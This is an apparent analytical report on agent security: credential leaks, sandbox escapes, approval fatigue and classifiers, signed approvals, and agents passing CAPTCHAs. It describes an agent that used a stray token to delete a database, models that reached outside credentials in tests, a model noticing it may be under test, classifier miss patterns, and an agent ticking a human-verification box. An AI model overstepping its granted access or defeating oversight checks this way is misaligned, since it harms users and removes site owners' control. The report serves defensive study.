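The last fault was that Railway's API deleted volumes immediately, while its website gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion. Railway has since added the same delay to the API. PocketOS also lost less than Crane believed on Saturday, because Railway had kept separate backups at another site that only appeared unavailable after the deletion.

The delay is probably the most dependable of these fixes, because it works equally well against a confused agent, a thief with a stolen token and a tired employee. However, it only helps with actions a company can hold back, and nobody can recall a file that an agent has already published.

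Cooper told ABC News that the customer's AI had been "granted" a token with full permissions. By Crane's account, nobody gave the agent the token, and it used one he had left in a file it could read.

Abdelwahab recommends that agents connect through Railway's MCP server instead. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent can access, and the agent gets short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. This keeps Railway tokens off the disk, but Abdelwahab goes too far in claiming that an agent then cannot go rogue. PocketOS's agent bypassed the tools meant for it, and an agent on the MCP server could do the same if an old token were still in a file.

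### How many keys are within reach

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 28.65 million new secrets, such as keys and passwords, in code that developers published on GitHub in 2025, 34% more than the year before. But the number of commits, the batches of changes that developers save, grew by 43%, so there were slightly fewer new secrets per commit. Much of the increase therefore comes from people publishing more code rather than becoming more careless. GitGuardian sells software that finds leaked secrets, and its count depends on what that software recognises.

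Of commits made with Claude Code, 3.2% leaked secrets, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. GitGuardian warns against blaming the tool alone, since a person decides what to accept and publish. Inexperience may explain part of the gap, because newcomers may rely on coding agents more than other developers. More than half of the developers active on public GitHub in 2025 were new that year.

Public leaks are only a rough guide to what happened at PocketOS, where the token was in the company's own files. GitGuardian's web page for the report, *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026), also covers internal code repositories, 32.2% of which held at least one secret, compared with 5.6% of public ones. GitGuardian also studied 6,943 machines infected by Shai-Hulud, a self-spreading program that steals developers' keys, and found that 44% held more than ten secrets. But most of those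 machines were automated build servers, so the figure doesn't describe a typical laptop.

*Agent Authenticator* reports that in 2025, malicious versions of Nx, a popular developer tool, used AI tools already installed on developers' machines to search for credentials, and stole 2,349 of them from 1,079 machines.

Connecting an agent to other services often puts more keys on the disk. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in published configuration files for MCP, and 2,117 of them still worked. It noted that popular setup guides tell developers to put keys in these files. *Agent Authenticator* cites an analysis of 5,205 MCP servers, which found that 53% relied on fixed keys or personal tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth.

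A coding agent can also store a key when a developer approves a command. Lakera's *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys* explains that when a developer clicks "allow always" for a command in Claude Code, the program saves the exact command in a settings file, including any key it contains. Lakera, a security company, scanned about 46,500 packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript code, and found the settings file in 428 of them. Thirty-three of the files contained credentials, including tokens for publishing new versions of packages. The leak is rare, affecting one package in about 1,550, but the developers who caused it were only trying to avoid being asked again. Scanners can easily miss these keys because they sit inside saved commands, according to TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026).

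Keys also leak through skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that people download to teach an agent a task. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, examined 17,022 skills from a public marketplace and ran the suspicious ones with fake credentials. They found leaks in 520 skills, or about one in 33, and only 83 of those skills were malicious.

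Most of the other leaks happened because a programmer added a line that prints a key on the screen, to check that it has loaded, and forgot to remove it. Normally only the person at that screen sees the key. But agent software passes printed output to the model, so the key ends up in the conversation, where a later question or a planted instruction could get the model to reveal it. After Chen and colleagues reported the problem, developers fixed most of the skills that had keys written into them, but copies that other people had made still contained the keys.

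Settings can add to the danger by letting an agent do too much. *Scanning the Harness* (2026) found a security weakness in 15.4% of the coding-agent setups it sampled. The weaknesses included broad permission to run commands and outside tools that weren't locked to a specific version, so they could change without notice.

### How often models use what they find

Anthropic tests whether its models use credentials or files from outside the sandbox, the closed environment assigned to them, and weakens the sandbox for the test. In November 2026, Help Net Security reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 used outside credentials or files in 3.1% of scenarios and Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, compared with 39% for the older Mythos 5.

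In 1,000 such scenarios, Mythos 5 would have gone outside about 390 times and Mythos 5.2 about 31 times. That is a large improvement, but the difference between the two newer models is too small to mean much. The rates cover scenarios where a barrier is weak, so they don't measure how often a model misuses a key in ordinary work. They also count files and credentials together, so the rate for credentials alone may be lower. Mythos 5.2 stated more often than other recent Claude models that it might be in a test, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

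Anthropic reports that an outside partner also saw Mythos 5.1 read files beyond its environment, and rates the incident as low in severity.

PocketOS used none of these models, and its agent didn't need a weak sandbox because the token was in a file it could already open. A developer whose agent runs hundreds of tasks a week in a folder full of keys shouldn't rely on a rate of about 3% for safety, especially when using a key once can delete a database.

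### Keys that expire

The simplest remedy is to issue keys that expire soon. The PocketOS token was long-lived, so it still worked when the agent found it. If it had expired an hour after Crane finished with the domains, the agent could not have used it.

People rarely cancel old keys. When GitGuardian retested secrets that had been valid in 2022, more than 64% still worked in January 2026. The company attributes this to fear of breaking something, since a live service may depend on a forgotten key. If keys expire automatically, nobody has to remember to cancel them, but a program has to issue new ones, as OAuth does with refresh tokens. Otherwise developers have to log in again every hour, and some will look for a key that lasts longer.

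Making keys expire quickly also does little to limit what an agent can do with a key that still works. The deletion took nine seconds, so an agent with a new key with full permissions would have had plenty of time.

### A broker that makes the call

A developer can also keep the key away from the agent altogether and have another program use it, for example when the agent needs to send requests to a paid AI service. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) presents a prototype of such a program, a broker that runs on the same computer as the agent.

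1. The agent opens a session, and the broker asks the operating system which program is calling.
2. The agent requests permission for one kind of action, such as sending requests to a single address at the service.
3. The broker checks the request against the owner's policy. If it agrees, it gives the agent a handle, a reference that works only in that session.
4. The agent sends its request with the handle. The broker checks that the handle hasn't expired or exceeded its quota, that the request isn't a copy of an earlier one, and that its contents have the permitted form.
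5. The broker adds the key, makes the call, removes any credentials from the answer and passes it back. It also records the action in a log designed to reveal tampering.

The broker keeps the secret from the model, as a password manager does when it signs an agent in. For logins to remote servers, the broker itself runs a short list of approved commands.

The check on the contents would have mattered at PocketOS, because Railway's API takes many commands at one web address. A broker that checked only the address could have let through a deletion as well as a change of domain. With Jin and colleagues' design, the owner could permit only the domain commands, but somebody has to write down the permitted form for each one. The broker also protects only the keys people give it, so an agent could still pick up a forgotten token from a file.

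In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) report a small test of a commercial version of the idea, a vault from Corvic, the company they work for. The agent's code gets only the name of a connection, such as GitHub, and the vault adds the key to requests to that service's address.

On 27 September they ran 16 checks from inside the agent's environment, and all 16 passed. A request to GitHub succeeded although the code that sent it had no key. They found no key in the 20 environment variables or in 12 places where programs usually store credentials. They sent requests to three sites that repeat back whatever they receive, and no key appeared in the replies. OpenAI's service rejected a request because it carried no key, so the vault hadn't sent the GitHub key there.

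An economic data service refused one connection because the vault put the service's key in the wrong part of the request. No secret leaked, but a developer in a hurry might respond by pasting the key into the code.

Kenney and colleagues acknowledge that sixteen checks can't establish how often the vault would fail. They didn't run an established set of prompt-injection attacks or test what happens when a site redirects a request elsewhere. They also used their own judgement to score several dangers before and after adding the vault, on a scale up to 25. The danger from a key pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the danger from a connection with excessive powers fell only from 20 to 15. PocketOS's problem was mainly excessive powers. Even with its all-powerful token in the vault, its agent could have deleted the database without seeing the token.

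Banks follow the same principle with their own agents, from which they keep passwords, as Reuters reported in November 2026.

Gathering keys in one place also gives thieves a reason to attack it. Railway stores keys for its customers' programs, and on 20 and 21 October 2026 an attacker got into its systems. Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026), in *Incident Report*, write that the attacker obtained and decrypted stored values from at most 1.85% of customer workspaces, or about 100,000. They believe the attacker wanted to sell keys for AI services. Part of the attack worked because another internal system also accepted a credential meant only for building customers' software. The PocketOS deletion six months earlier also involved an overly powerful credential.

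### Keys locked in hardware

*Agent Authenticator*, the proposed equivalent of passkeys for agents, would keep each key inside a security chip that never releases it. A separate program on the computer would use the chip to sign the agent's requests, with a different key for each service. The software that runs the agent, not the model, would supply the service's address, so a misled model couldn't get a signature for a fake site.

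A person would first use her passkey to sign a mandate, a statement of which services the agent may use, what it may do there and until when. She could also list actions that need her approval each time. For those, the program would send a summary to her phone, and each approval would cover only that action. The service would then issue a short-lived token tied to the agent's key by DPoP.

If the mandate had covered only domain changes, the program would have refused to sign the deletion at PocketOS. If Crane had instead allowed deletions with approval, he would have seen a request on his phone to delete a volume and could have asked the agent what it was doing.

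This design has not been fully implemented, and it would work properly only with services that agree to check the signatures. With other services, the program would obtain ordinary tokens and hide them from the model, but those tokens would be as powerful as they are now. The design also would not protect against someone with administrator control of the computer.

The mandates may be the weak point, because people would have to write them carefully. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) found explicit permissions in only 31 of 6,145 configuration files for coding agents, or 0.5%. It calls the figure indicative, and some developers may set permissions elsewhere. But 33% of files for GitHub Actions, an older system for automating work on code, had explicit permissions. A developer who finds mandates tiresome could sign one that allows everything, as Crane unknowingly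 did with his token. If she instead asks to approve every action, she will get requests on her phone all day.

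## Approval requests and why people stop reading them

After PocketOS, a cautious developer might want to review every step before her coding agent takes it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long worked this way by default. Before running a command or changing a file, it asked the user to allow or refuse. Users allowed nearly everything, and in tests people allowed most of the dangerous commands too. People seem to judge better when an agent asks rarely and explains what is at stake, but then software has to choose which steps to ask about.

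### 97 approvals in every 100

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier company post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. These figures alone don't prove that users are careless, because most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve most of them too.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

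Psychologists call this decline habituation, in which people react less and less to something that keeps recurring without consequence. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites research from 2010 in which people accepted consent boxes because the boxes looked familiar. Anthropic's testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer with a live database.

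Some prompts are hard to judge, which may help explain why so few people refused even at the start, before habituation could set in. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but lets the agent run whatever code that file contains. The study examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31. In 80, the user had let the agent approve its own actions, usually to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

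Many people reach the same point more gradually. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a small study of 16 agent users, 13 said they chose "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts, and only three read prompts carefully. Each prompt uses up some of the limited effort people will put into security, which Beautement and colleagues called a compliance budget. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions now start in a mode that skips all permission prompts.

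### Login prompts sent until someone accepts

Attackers were exploiting this weariness before agents became common. In September 2022, someone broke into the account of a contractor for the ride-hailing company Uber. According to Uber's *Security update* (2022), the attacker had probably bought the contractor's password after malware stole it from a personal device. The account also required multi-factor authentication, so each time the attacker tried to log in, the contractor received a request to approve the login. The contractor ignored or refused the requests at first but eventually accepted one.

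From there the attacker got into other employees' accounts, posted a message to the whole company and downloaded internal messages and some invoice information. Uber found no sign that the attacker had reached customers' accounts or the systems that run its apps. Security specialists call the technique MFA bombing or MFA fatigue.

NIST warns of the same danger in agents that ask too often, calling it "a severe risk of consent fatigue", another name for approval fatigue. The contractor had good reason to be suspicious of every request, but an agent's user has usually asked for the work and nearly all of the requests are genuine, so she learns to accept them. She can then make the contractor's mistake without an attacker wearing her down.

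NIST also points out that an agent may ask for information as well as permission. Someone used to answering prompts about which file to use might automatically type in a password when asked for one. The Model Context Protocol's rules warn against using such prompts to request sensitive information.

### A classifier that answers for the user

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code on its individual and team plans. A classifier, here an AI model that allows or blocks each action, now makes many of the decisions users used to make.

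1. Claude Code allows low-risk actions without review, including reading files and editing those inside the project, where a developer can check and undo the changes.
2. The classifier makes a quick yes-or-no decision on everything else, such as commands and web requests, and blocks anything doubtful.
3. If it blocks an action, it examines the action again with step-by-step reasoning and may release it.
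4. If the block stands, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to step in.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the pages and files the agent has read, so neither a persuasive excuse nor a planted instruction can influence it directly. One of its rules blocks an agent from searching for other keys after a login error. The agent at PocketOS did almost exactly this, but it ran in Cursor, which doesn't use this classifier.

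The error rates vary a good deal between tests.

| Test | Cases | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff | 10,000 | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | 17% missed |
| Invented attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 5.7% missed |
| Dangerous commands shown to the testers | 1,053 | 11% missed |

The 17% is about nine actions, so the true rate could be quite different. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For example, if a user asked the agent to tidy up a proposed code change, the classifier might treat that as permission for the agent to overwrite part of the project's history.

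Among the testers' commands, the classifier blocked 800 that a person had approved, while people refused only six that the classifier had allowed. Having a tester review everything the classifier allowed would have raised the number of dangerous commands caught from 937 to 943.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. Anthropic produced or commissioned all these figures, and it benefits when its agents run longer without interruption. But it also advises developers to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

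### A hundred prompts or five

Suppose an agent asks its user for approval 100 times a day, and one of those requests is harmful. The user reads every tenth request and accepts the others unread. If he always recognises a harmful request when he reads it, he has a 10% chance of stopping it each day. Over 20 working days, he stops about two harmful actions and approves about 18.

Suppose the agent asks only five times a day and he reads all five requests. If the software picked the five at random, they would include the harmful action only 5% of the time. The shorter list protects him better than the longer one only if it includes the harmful action more than 10% of the time. If the software were as good at choosing requests as auto mode was at blocking the testers' commands, he would see the harmful request on 89% of days and stop about 18 in 20.

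*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), which simulated tired users, likewise concludes that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are those that matter. It assumed a rate at which people tire rather than measuring it.

Even people who read a prompt don't always recognise the harm. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 12 decisions each about an agent's requests, half of which broke a restriction the user had set earlier. In one scenario, the user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the filename looks ordinary, so the user can't spot the problem from the request alone.

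Participants approved 55% of the harmful requests with a conventional prompt, and 24% with one that repeated the restriction and explained the combined effect of the agent's steps. Most of the improvement seems to come from the extra information, because a plain list of the same events lowered the rate to 32.5%, and the remaining difference could be chance. The explanations also made people slightly more reluctant to approve harmless requests. They approved 86% of these, compared with 92% with the conventional prompt.

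The median decision took 16.3 seconds with the conventional prompt and 33.2 seconds with the explanation. In the example, ten conventional prompts would take 163 seconds to read and five explained ones would take 166. In about the same time, the user's chance of stopping the harmful action would rise from 4.5% (10% × 45%) to about 68% (89% × 76%). These estimates are rough because they combine unrelated experiments, but the gap is large.

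### What people want to approve

People's preferences help somewhat in choosing the five. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, July 2026) reports on 20 computer science undergraduates who used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. Each student gave it five tasks and then rated, from 1 to 5, how much they wanted it to ask before acting. The average was 4.65 for writing and sending an email to a professor, and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other four tasks, which were finding a payment deadline, comparing internship offers, planning a schedule and checking an assignment before submission.

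All 20 participants said the riskiest part of the email task was that the agent sent the message without asking. Most thought the email was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for cases where the user accepts the quality of the work but wishes the agent hadn't gone ahead. One student had told the agent to send the email once it was written and still expected a chance to review it first.

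The assignment check had higher stakes, since a mistake could mean handing in the wrong file, but the agent only gave advice. An email reaches another person and can't be unsent. The study can't separate these two features, because the tasks differed in other ways. The students also gave their ratings after a single email, before they could tire of confirmations.

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. Participants considered nine hypothetical tasks, each from a different area of life, and rated how much they wanted to hand over to AI, from 0 (none of the task) to 4 (all of it). They wanted to hand over the most in travel (2.40 on average) and communication (2.37), and the least in mental health (1.51). Overall, they chose to hand over the entire task in 15% of answers and none of it in 16%.

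Some respondents wanted to make the final decision themselves. One wanted an agent that arranged appointments to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". But only 8.8% of the written answers explicitly mentioned review, approval or another form of control. The question didn't ask about approval directly, so others may have taken it for granted.

Communication also had the highest share of people who wanted AI to do everything, at 25%, which is hard to reconcile with the students' reaction to the email. But the category covered more than emails to professors, and the survey respondents were imagining an agent, while the students had just watched one send something in their name. I would rely more on the students' reaction for the final step and on the survey for the steps before it.

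### Whether agents should ask often

The main argument for asking for approval often is that only the user knows what she wanted. Anthropic's classifier is also weakest on this point, since most of its misses that were examined involved errors about what the user had permitted. She could often settle that question in seconds.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who didn't work in software supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the user's request, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who were asked to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven. Those who were asked about only ten actions selected by an AI model, including all seven, blocked 53.9%. Those who set their own rules in advance blocked about 40%.

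These participants did far better than Anthropic's testers, but they had an easier job. The prompts described everyday actions in plain language, supervising the agent was their only task, and the session took about 11 minutes. The testers were trying to get through coding work and had to interpret commands. In Yan's study, the group with ten prompts did no better than the group with 18, which counts against the idea that people automatically read more carefully when there are fewer prompts.

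The argument against frequent approval is that people can't keep up this level of attention all day, and that many eventually switch the prompts off, which leaves them less safe than a few well-chosen prompts would have. Frequent requests also make approvals less useful as evidence. A company may record each click as proof that the user authorised an action, which can leave her responsible for something she never read. NIST warns that clicking without thinking undermines the accountability that approval is supposed to provide.

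Frequent approval requests seem worthwhile for a short errand that the agent describes in plain language. They are much harder to justify for a coding agent that runs hundreds of commands a day, because few people will still be reading the requests when a harmful command appears.

### Plans, costly steps and standing rules

An agent can ask the user to approve a whole plan before it starts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) names the coding agent Devin as one that does this, and NIST mentions approved "flight plans" as a way to reduce consent fatigue. Plans give people more to judge than the single line of code in a typical prompt. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. Many of those rejections may be about the plan's quality rather than safety, but they suggest that people read plans.

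Approving a plan is a weak safeguard because the agent writes the plan before it knows what it will encounter. At PocketOS, the agent could have proposed fixing any login problems in the test environment, and Crane would probably have approved. It turned to deleting a volume only when it ran into a login problem. OAuth consent screens have the same weakness. Plans work better if the agent must ask again whenever it departs from them, though frequent departures would bring the prompts back.

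Another option is to ask only about steps that cost money, affect other people or can't be undone. This matches what the students wanted, and it needn't be tiresome. In the simulations in *Approve What, Exactly?*, agents completed all 97 ordinary tasks with an average of 0.75 approval prompts per task.

But a series of steps that each risk little harm can add up to serious harm. In the same simulations, an attack that split a payment into small pieces succeeded every time unless the system also limited the total. The invoice file is harder to catch, because sending a file to an approved auditor is routine and the harm comes from what the agent put in the file earlier. To detect that, software has to track where the contents came from. The tracking system that Hossain and colleagues built detected 89% of such violations in their own tests.

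Standing rules let the user decide once. Yan's rule-setting group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. When prompted, they approved 67% of the actions that went beyond the user's request, compared with 40% in the group that was asked about every action. Perhaps setting rules made them feel the agent was already under control. They had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that their agents carried out.

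Software could also learn rules from a user's past decisions, but the danger is that some of those decisions were approvals she gave without reading. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust. A system trained on 97% approval could infer that its user permits nearly everything. Yan also cites simulations of an earlier system, Janus, in which a rule that suited one case didn't always fit a later one.

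Narrow rules are safer. With the prototype in *Options, Not Clicks*, a user can allow an action within limits, such as sending email only to addresses at her own company, and the agent asks again if an action falls outside them. Participants granted such limited permissions 3.5 times as often as with the comparison design. People apparently don't insist on "Always Allow" when a prompt offers an option between that and being asked every time.

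### Approvals signed with a passkey

An ordinary click on "Allow" doesn't prove what the user saw, and the agent may change the details afterwards. A signed approval ties the user's consent to one exact action. She reviews the details and unlocks a key on her device, perhaps with a fingerprint, to sign them. If the agent then changes the amount or the recipient, the signature no longer matches and the service can refuse. 1Password also asks for a fingerprint before it signs an agent in, but there the user approves access to an account rather than one specific action.

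Agent payment schemes apply this to shopping. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, uses signed records called mandates. Suppose a shopper wants an agent to buy her a pair of shoes for $80. The purchase works roughly like this, as Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained* describes it:

1. The shop prepares a checkout with the shoes and the price.
2. The shopper reviews it and signs a checkout mandate, which covers what she is buying, and a linked payment mandate, which covers the payment.
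3. The agent sends the payment mandate to the company that manages her payment details. That company checks it and returns a credential for the payment.
4. The agent gives this credential and the checkout mandate to the shop, which makes sure that the checkout is the one it prepared and then takes the payment.
5. Receipts for the checkout and the payment complete the record.

If the agent orders the wrong shoes, the shopper and the shop can both use the mandates as evidence. That evidence protects her if the order differs from what she signed, but supports the shop if she signed without reading.

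She can also sign in advance and leave the agent to buy later, for example when the shoes come back into stock. The mandates then set limits, such as which shops and items she will accept. This avoids interrupting her, but as with any standing rule, a pair she would hate can still fall within the limits.

Google has contributed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, and Mastercard has contributed a compatible system called Verifiable Intent, which lets users authorise and control what agents do for them. The alliance's payments group, led by members from Visa and Mastercard, is using both as a starting point for common standards. Representatives of CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair a separate working group on agent logins. Shikiar, the alliance's chief executive, wants users to be able to authorise agents with phishing-resistant methods, and services to be able to check that an agent acts for the person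 it claims to represent. The alliance is still developing the specifications, so shops and banks can't yet rely on a finished standard.

Some companies already sell signed approvals. Biometric Update's *Hypr and Proof bring human authorization controls to AI agent workflows* describes a product from the security company Hypr that connects a company's AI agents to human supervisors. Before an agent does something sensitive, its supervisor receives a request and can approve it with a passkey. A busy agent's supervisor could still receive request after request, as Uber's contractor did, and touching a sensor to approve them can become as automatic as clicking a button.

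Dominic Forrest, chief technology officer of the biometrics company iProov, argues that a passkey alone can't show whether the human or the agent approved something. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that iProov has released open-source software that asks for a live face instead. Forrest's objection is weaker for a passkey that needs a touch or a fingerprint, which an agent can't supply. A live face shows that a person was present, but not that they read the request. Forrest also mentioned people with more than a hundred agents working for them. If each agent asked for one approval a day, its owner would have more than 100 prompts to read.

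## CAPTCHAs and other checks for a human

In July 2025, a user of OpenAI's ChatGPT agent posted screenshots of the agent using a website that converts links. A checkbox from the internet company Cloudflare asked visitors to confirm they were human. Futurism reports that the agent ticked the box, explained that this was "necessary to prove I'm not a bot", and carried on with the conversion. *ChatGPT Agent's Ability to Bypass CAPTCHA Raises Security Concerns* (2025), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, classifies the event as a hazard, meaning that it could plausibly lead to harm but hadn't yet.

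Passwords and passkeys check who a visitor is, while a CAPTCHA checks only whether the visitor is a person. Agents can now pass many such tests, though far from all, which spares their users a small annoyance. But websites use the tests to protect everyone else from fake accounts and bulk buying. Some agents now identify themselves with a cryptographic signature instead. The signature shows which company's agent is visiting, but not whether a particular person authorised what the agent is doing.

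### What the checkbox measures

These tests are called CAPTCHAs, short for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) describes the idea as economic: the task should be easy for a person but make it too expensive to open thousands of accounts by machine.

Early CAPTCHAs showed distorted letters, and later ones asked visitors to pick out traffic lights. As software became able to solve both, designers began to study how visitors behave. Telegraph India's *Websites no longer trust visitors* lists mouse movements, typing speed, timing, the device and the internet address among the signals. @IT's *AIエージェント時代、CAPTCHAは消えるのか？* (2026) adds cookies from earlier visits and the frequency of requests. Clicking a checkbox is a small part of the test, because the testing service combines these signals into an estimate of risk. The service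 may show a puzzle only if the risk looks high.

An agent in the user's own browser shares her cookies, device and home connection, so her good record with a site may get the agent through without a puzzle.

An agent's behaviour can still reveal that it isn't human. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared seven browser agents with a group of people as they booked flights, shopped and used a forum on a test website. Typing, scrolling and mouse movements distinguished the agents from people and from one another, while technical details of the browser helped less when several agents shared them. The researchers' detector recognised all seven agents, and Cloudflare's recognised one. A commercial service may need stronger evidence than a detector in a study because it has to avoid locking out people with unusual habits.

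### How long people take and how often agents pass

People usually solve a CAPTCHA in seconds. For *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023) collected 1,000 solving times for each type and discarded the slowest 50, since those participants had probably turned to something else. Clicking a checkbox was quickest, with a median of 3.7 seconds, while sliders and small games generally took longer. People get a little faster with practice. In *Dazed & Confused* (2023), the first attempt at a checkbox was 35% slower than the tenth.

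Ticking one checkbox a day, at 3.7 seconds each, takes a little over 22 minutes a year. The interruption may bother an agent's user more than the lost time. If the agent stops at the box and waits, she has to come back to the computer for a few seconds' work, much as she does when an agent hands over a login page.

Agents' results vary much more. In *HLL*, Song, Su and colleagues (2026) built ten types of CAPTCHA and tested eight agents on them. Each agent looked at the page, acted and looked again until it submitted an answer or ran out of time or steps. The table gives average success rates for the five best agents.

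| Agent's model | Clean page | Cluttered page | Harder puzzles | Solving process also checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 79.2% | 62.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 65.8% | 24.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 37.0% | 26.3% |
| Grok 4 | 58.2% | 48.8% | 9.0% | 11.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.4% | 26.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% |

The columns aren't fully comparable, because the harder puzzles covered five of the ten types and the last column covered eight. In the last column, a correct answer counted only if the agent's recorded actions were consistent with properly solving the puzzle. Without that check, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 88% of the time on the same eight types.

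Success rates also varied widely between puzzles, which the averages don't show. All five of these agents could copy distorted text almost perfectly, but the best success rate for clicking icons in the right order was 55.5%. Song and colleagues used their own test pages and didn't reproduce everything a commercial detection system does, so results on real websites may differ. Newer models have also replaced most of those in the table.

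Designers can still make puzzles that are much easier for people than for agents. In *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026), people passed a new set of puzzles 98.8% of the time, and every agent did far worse. Even a very capable model can get stuck on a simple test. In *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, Schneier (2026) relays an account of a restricted-access Claude model that had to find the shape that didn't match the others. It went over the same images for so long that the test expired.

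Browserbase, which provides browsers for agents, doubts that new puzzles will help for long. According to @IT, the company argues that software can eventually learn any task with a correct answer. Browserbase would gain if websites gave up on puzzles, but the history of distorted-text CAPTCHAs supports its argument.

An agent with a 45% success rate fails its user more often than not on the first try. But if the site allowed retries, somebody using that agent to open 10,000 fake accounts would need an average of only 2.2 attempts per account, or about 22,000 in all. A test that stops more than half of all attempts may therefore only double an abuser's work. Abusers can also pay people to solve the puzzles, as Telegraph India notes, so even a test that no software could pass wouldn't keep them all out.

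### Whom the test protects

Suppose a band is selling 5,000 concert tickets, with a limit of four per customer. A fan sends an agent to buy hers, while a reseller sends a thousand agents. If all of them pass as people using ordinary browsers, the ticket seller may not be able to tell the fan's agent from the reseller's.

A fan who has an AI agent book concert tickets does nothing unfair. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) finds no meaningful difference between this and booking by hand. One more agent also hardly weakens the test. But once many fans use agents that pass as human, the seller can't tighten the test against resellers without also shutting out the fans' agents. As with the security advice that Herley studied, each user saves a little effort and other people bear most of the harm.

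An agent that identifies itself may still be blocked. Cloudflare announced in *Your site, your rules* (2026) that from 15 September it would block agents by default on pages that display ads, for all new domains. eWeek's *Deadline Set* reports that the change also covers existing customers on the free plan who haven't adjusted their settings. According to The Decoder (2026), the reasoning is that pages with ads are meant for human visitors. Site owners can change the default and can now set a separate rule for each of the leading personal agents.

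This kind of block works only on agents that Cloudflare recognises. If its detection still misses most other agents, as it did in Wang and colleagues' test, an agent that identifies itself loses access it could have kept by passing as a person. Agent makers then have a reason not to label their agents, and Perplexity's refusal to do so is part of its court case with Amazon.

### How an agent signs its requests

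Browsers and other programs identify themselves to websites with a line of text called the user agent. Anyone can copy it, and Cloudflare pointed out in 2025 that AI agents often use Chrome's. Cloudflare's proposed replacement, Web Bot Auth, adds a signature that an impostor can't produce. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes the current version, a September draft from a working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force. Meunier works for Cloudflare and Major for Google.

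1. The agent's company creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key and publishes the public one at a standard address on its own website.
2. Each time the agent requests a page, its software uses the private key to sign a short statement. This includes the address of the site it is visiting, the time, an expiry time and the place where the site can find the public key.
3. The site fetches the public key, or uses a copy that it saved earlier.
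4. The site checks the signature. If it is valid, the site knows that the request came from someone who holds a key published at that address, and decides whether to allow, limit or block it.

The user has no extra step and no new secret to protect, because the private key belongs to the company that runs the agent. A thief who stole the key could pass off his own programs as that company's agents. The company could withdraw the public key, but the draft has no way to cancel it everywhere at once, so some sites would keep accepting the stolen key until they refreshed their copies of the public key.

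Someone who intercepts a signed request might also reuse its signature. If the signature covers only the site's address, it remains valid for any page or action there until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours, and they let agents limit a signature to a single page.

ChatGPT agent was an early adopter of signed requests. In August 2025, a month after the checkbox screenshots, Willison showed that websites could identify the agent by these signatures. It could then tick a box to say it was human while the signature on the same request identified it as software. In *The age of agents*, Lee lists it among the first four members of Cloudflare's "signed agents" category, which lets site owners recognise such agents and apply their own rules to them.

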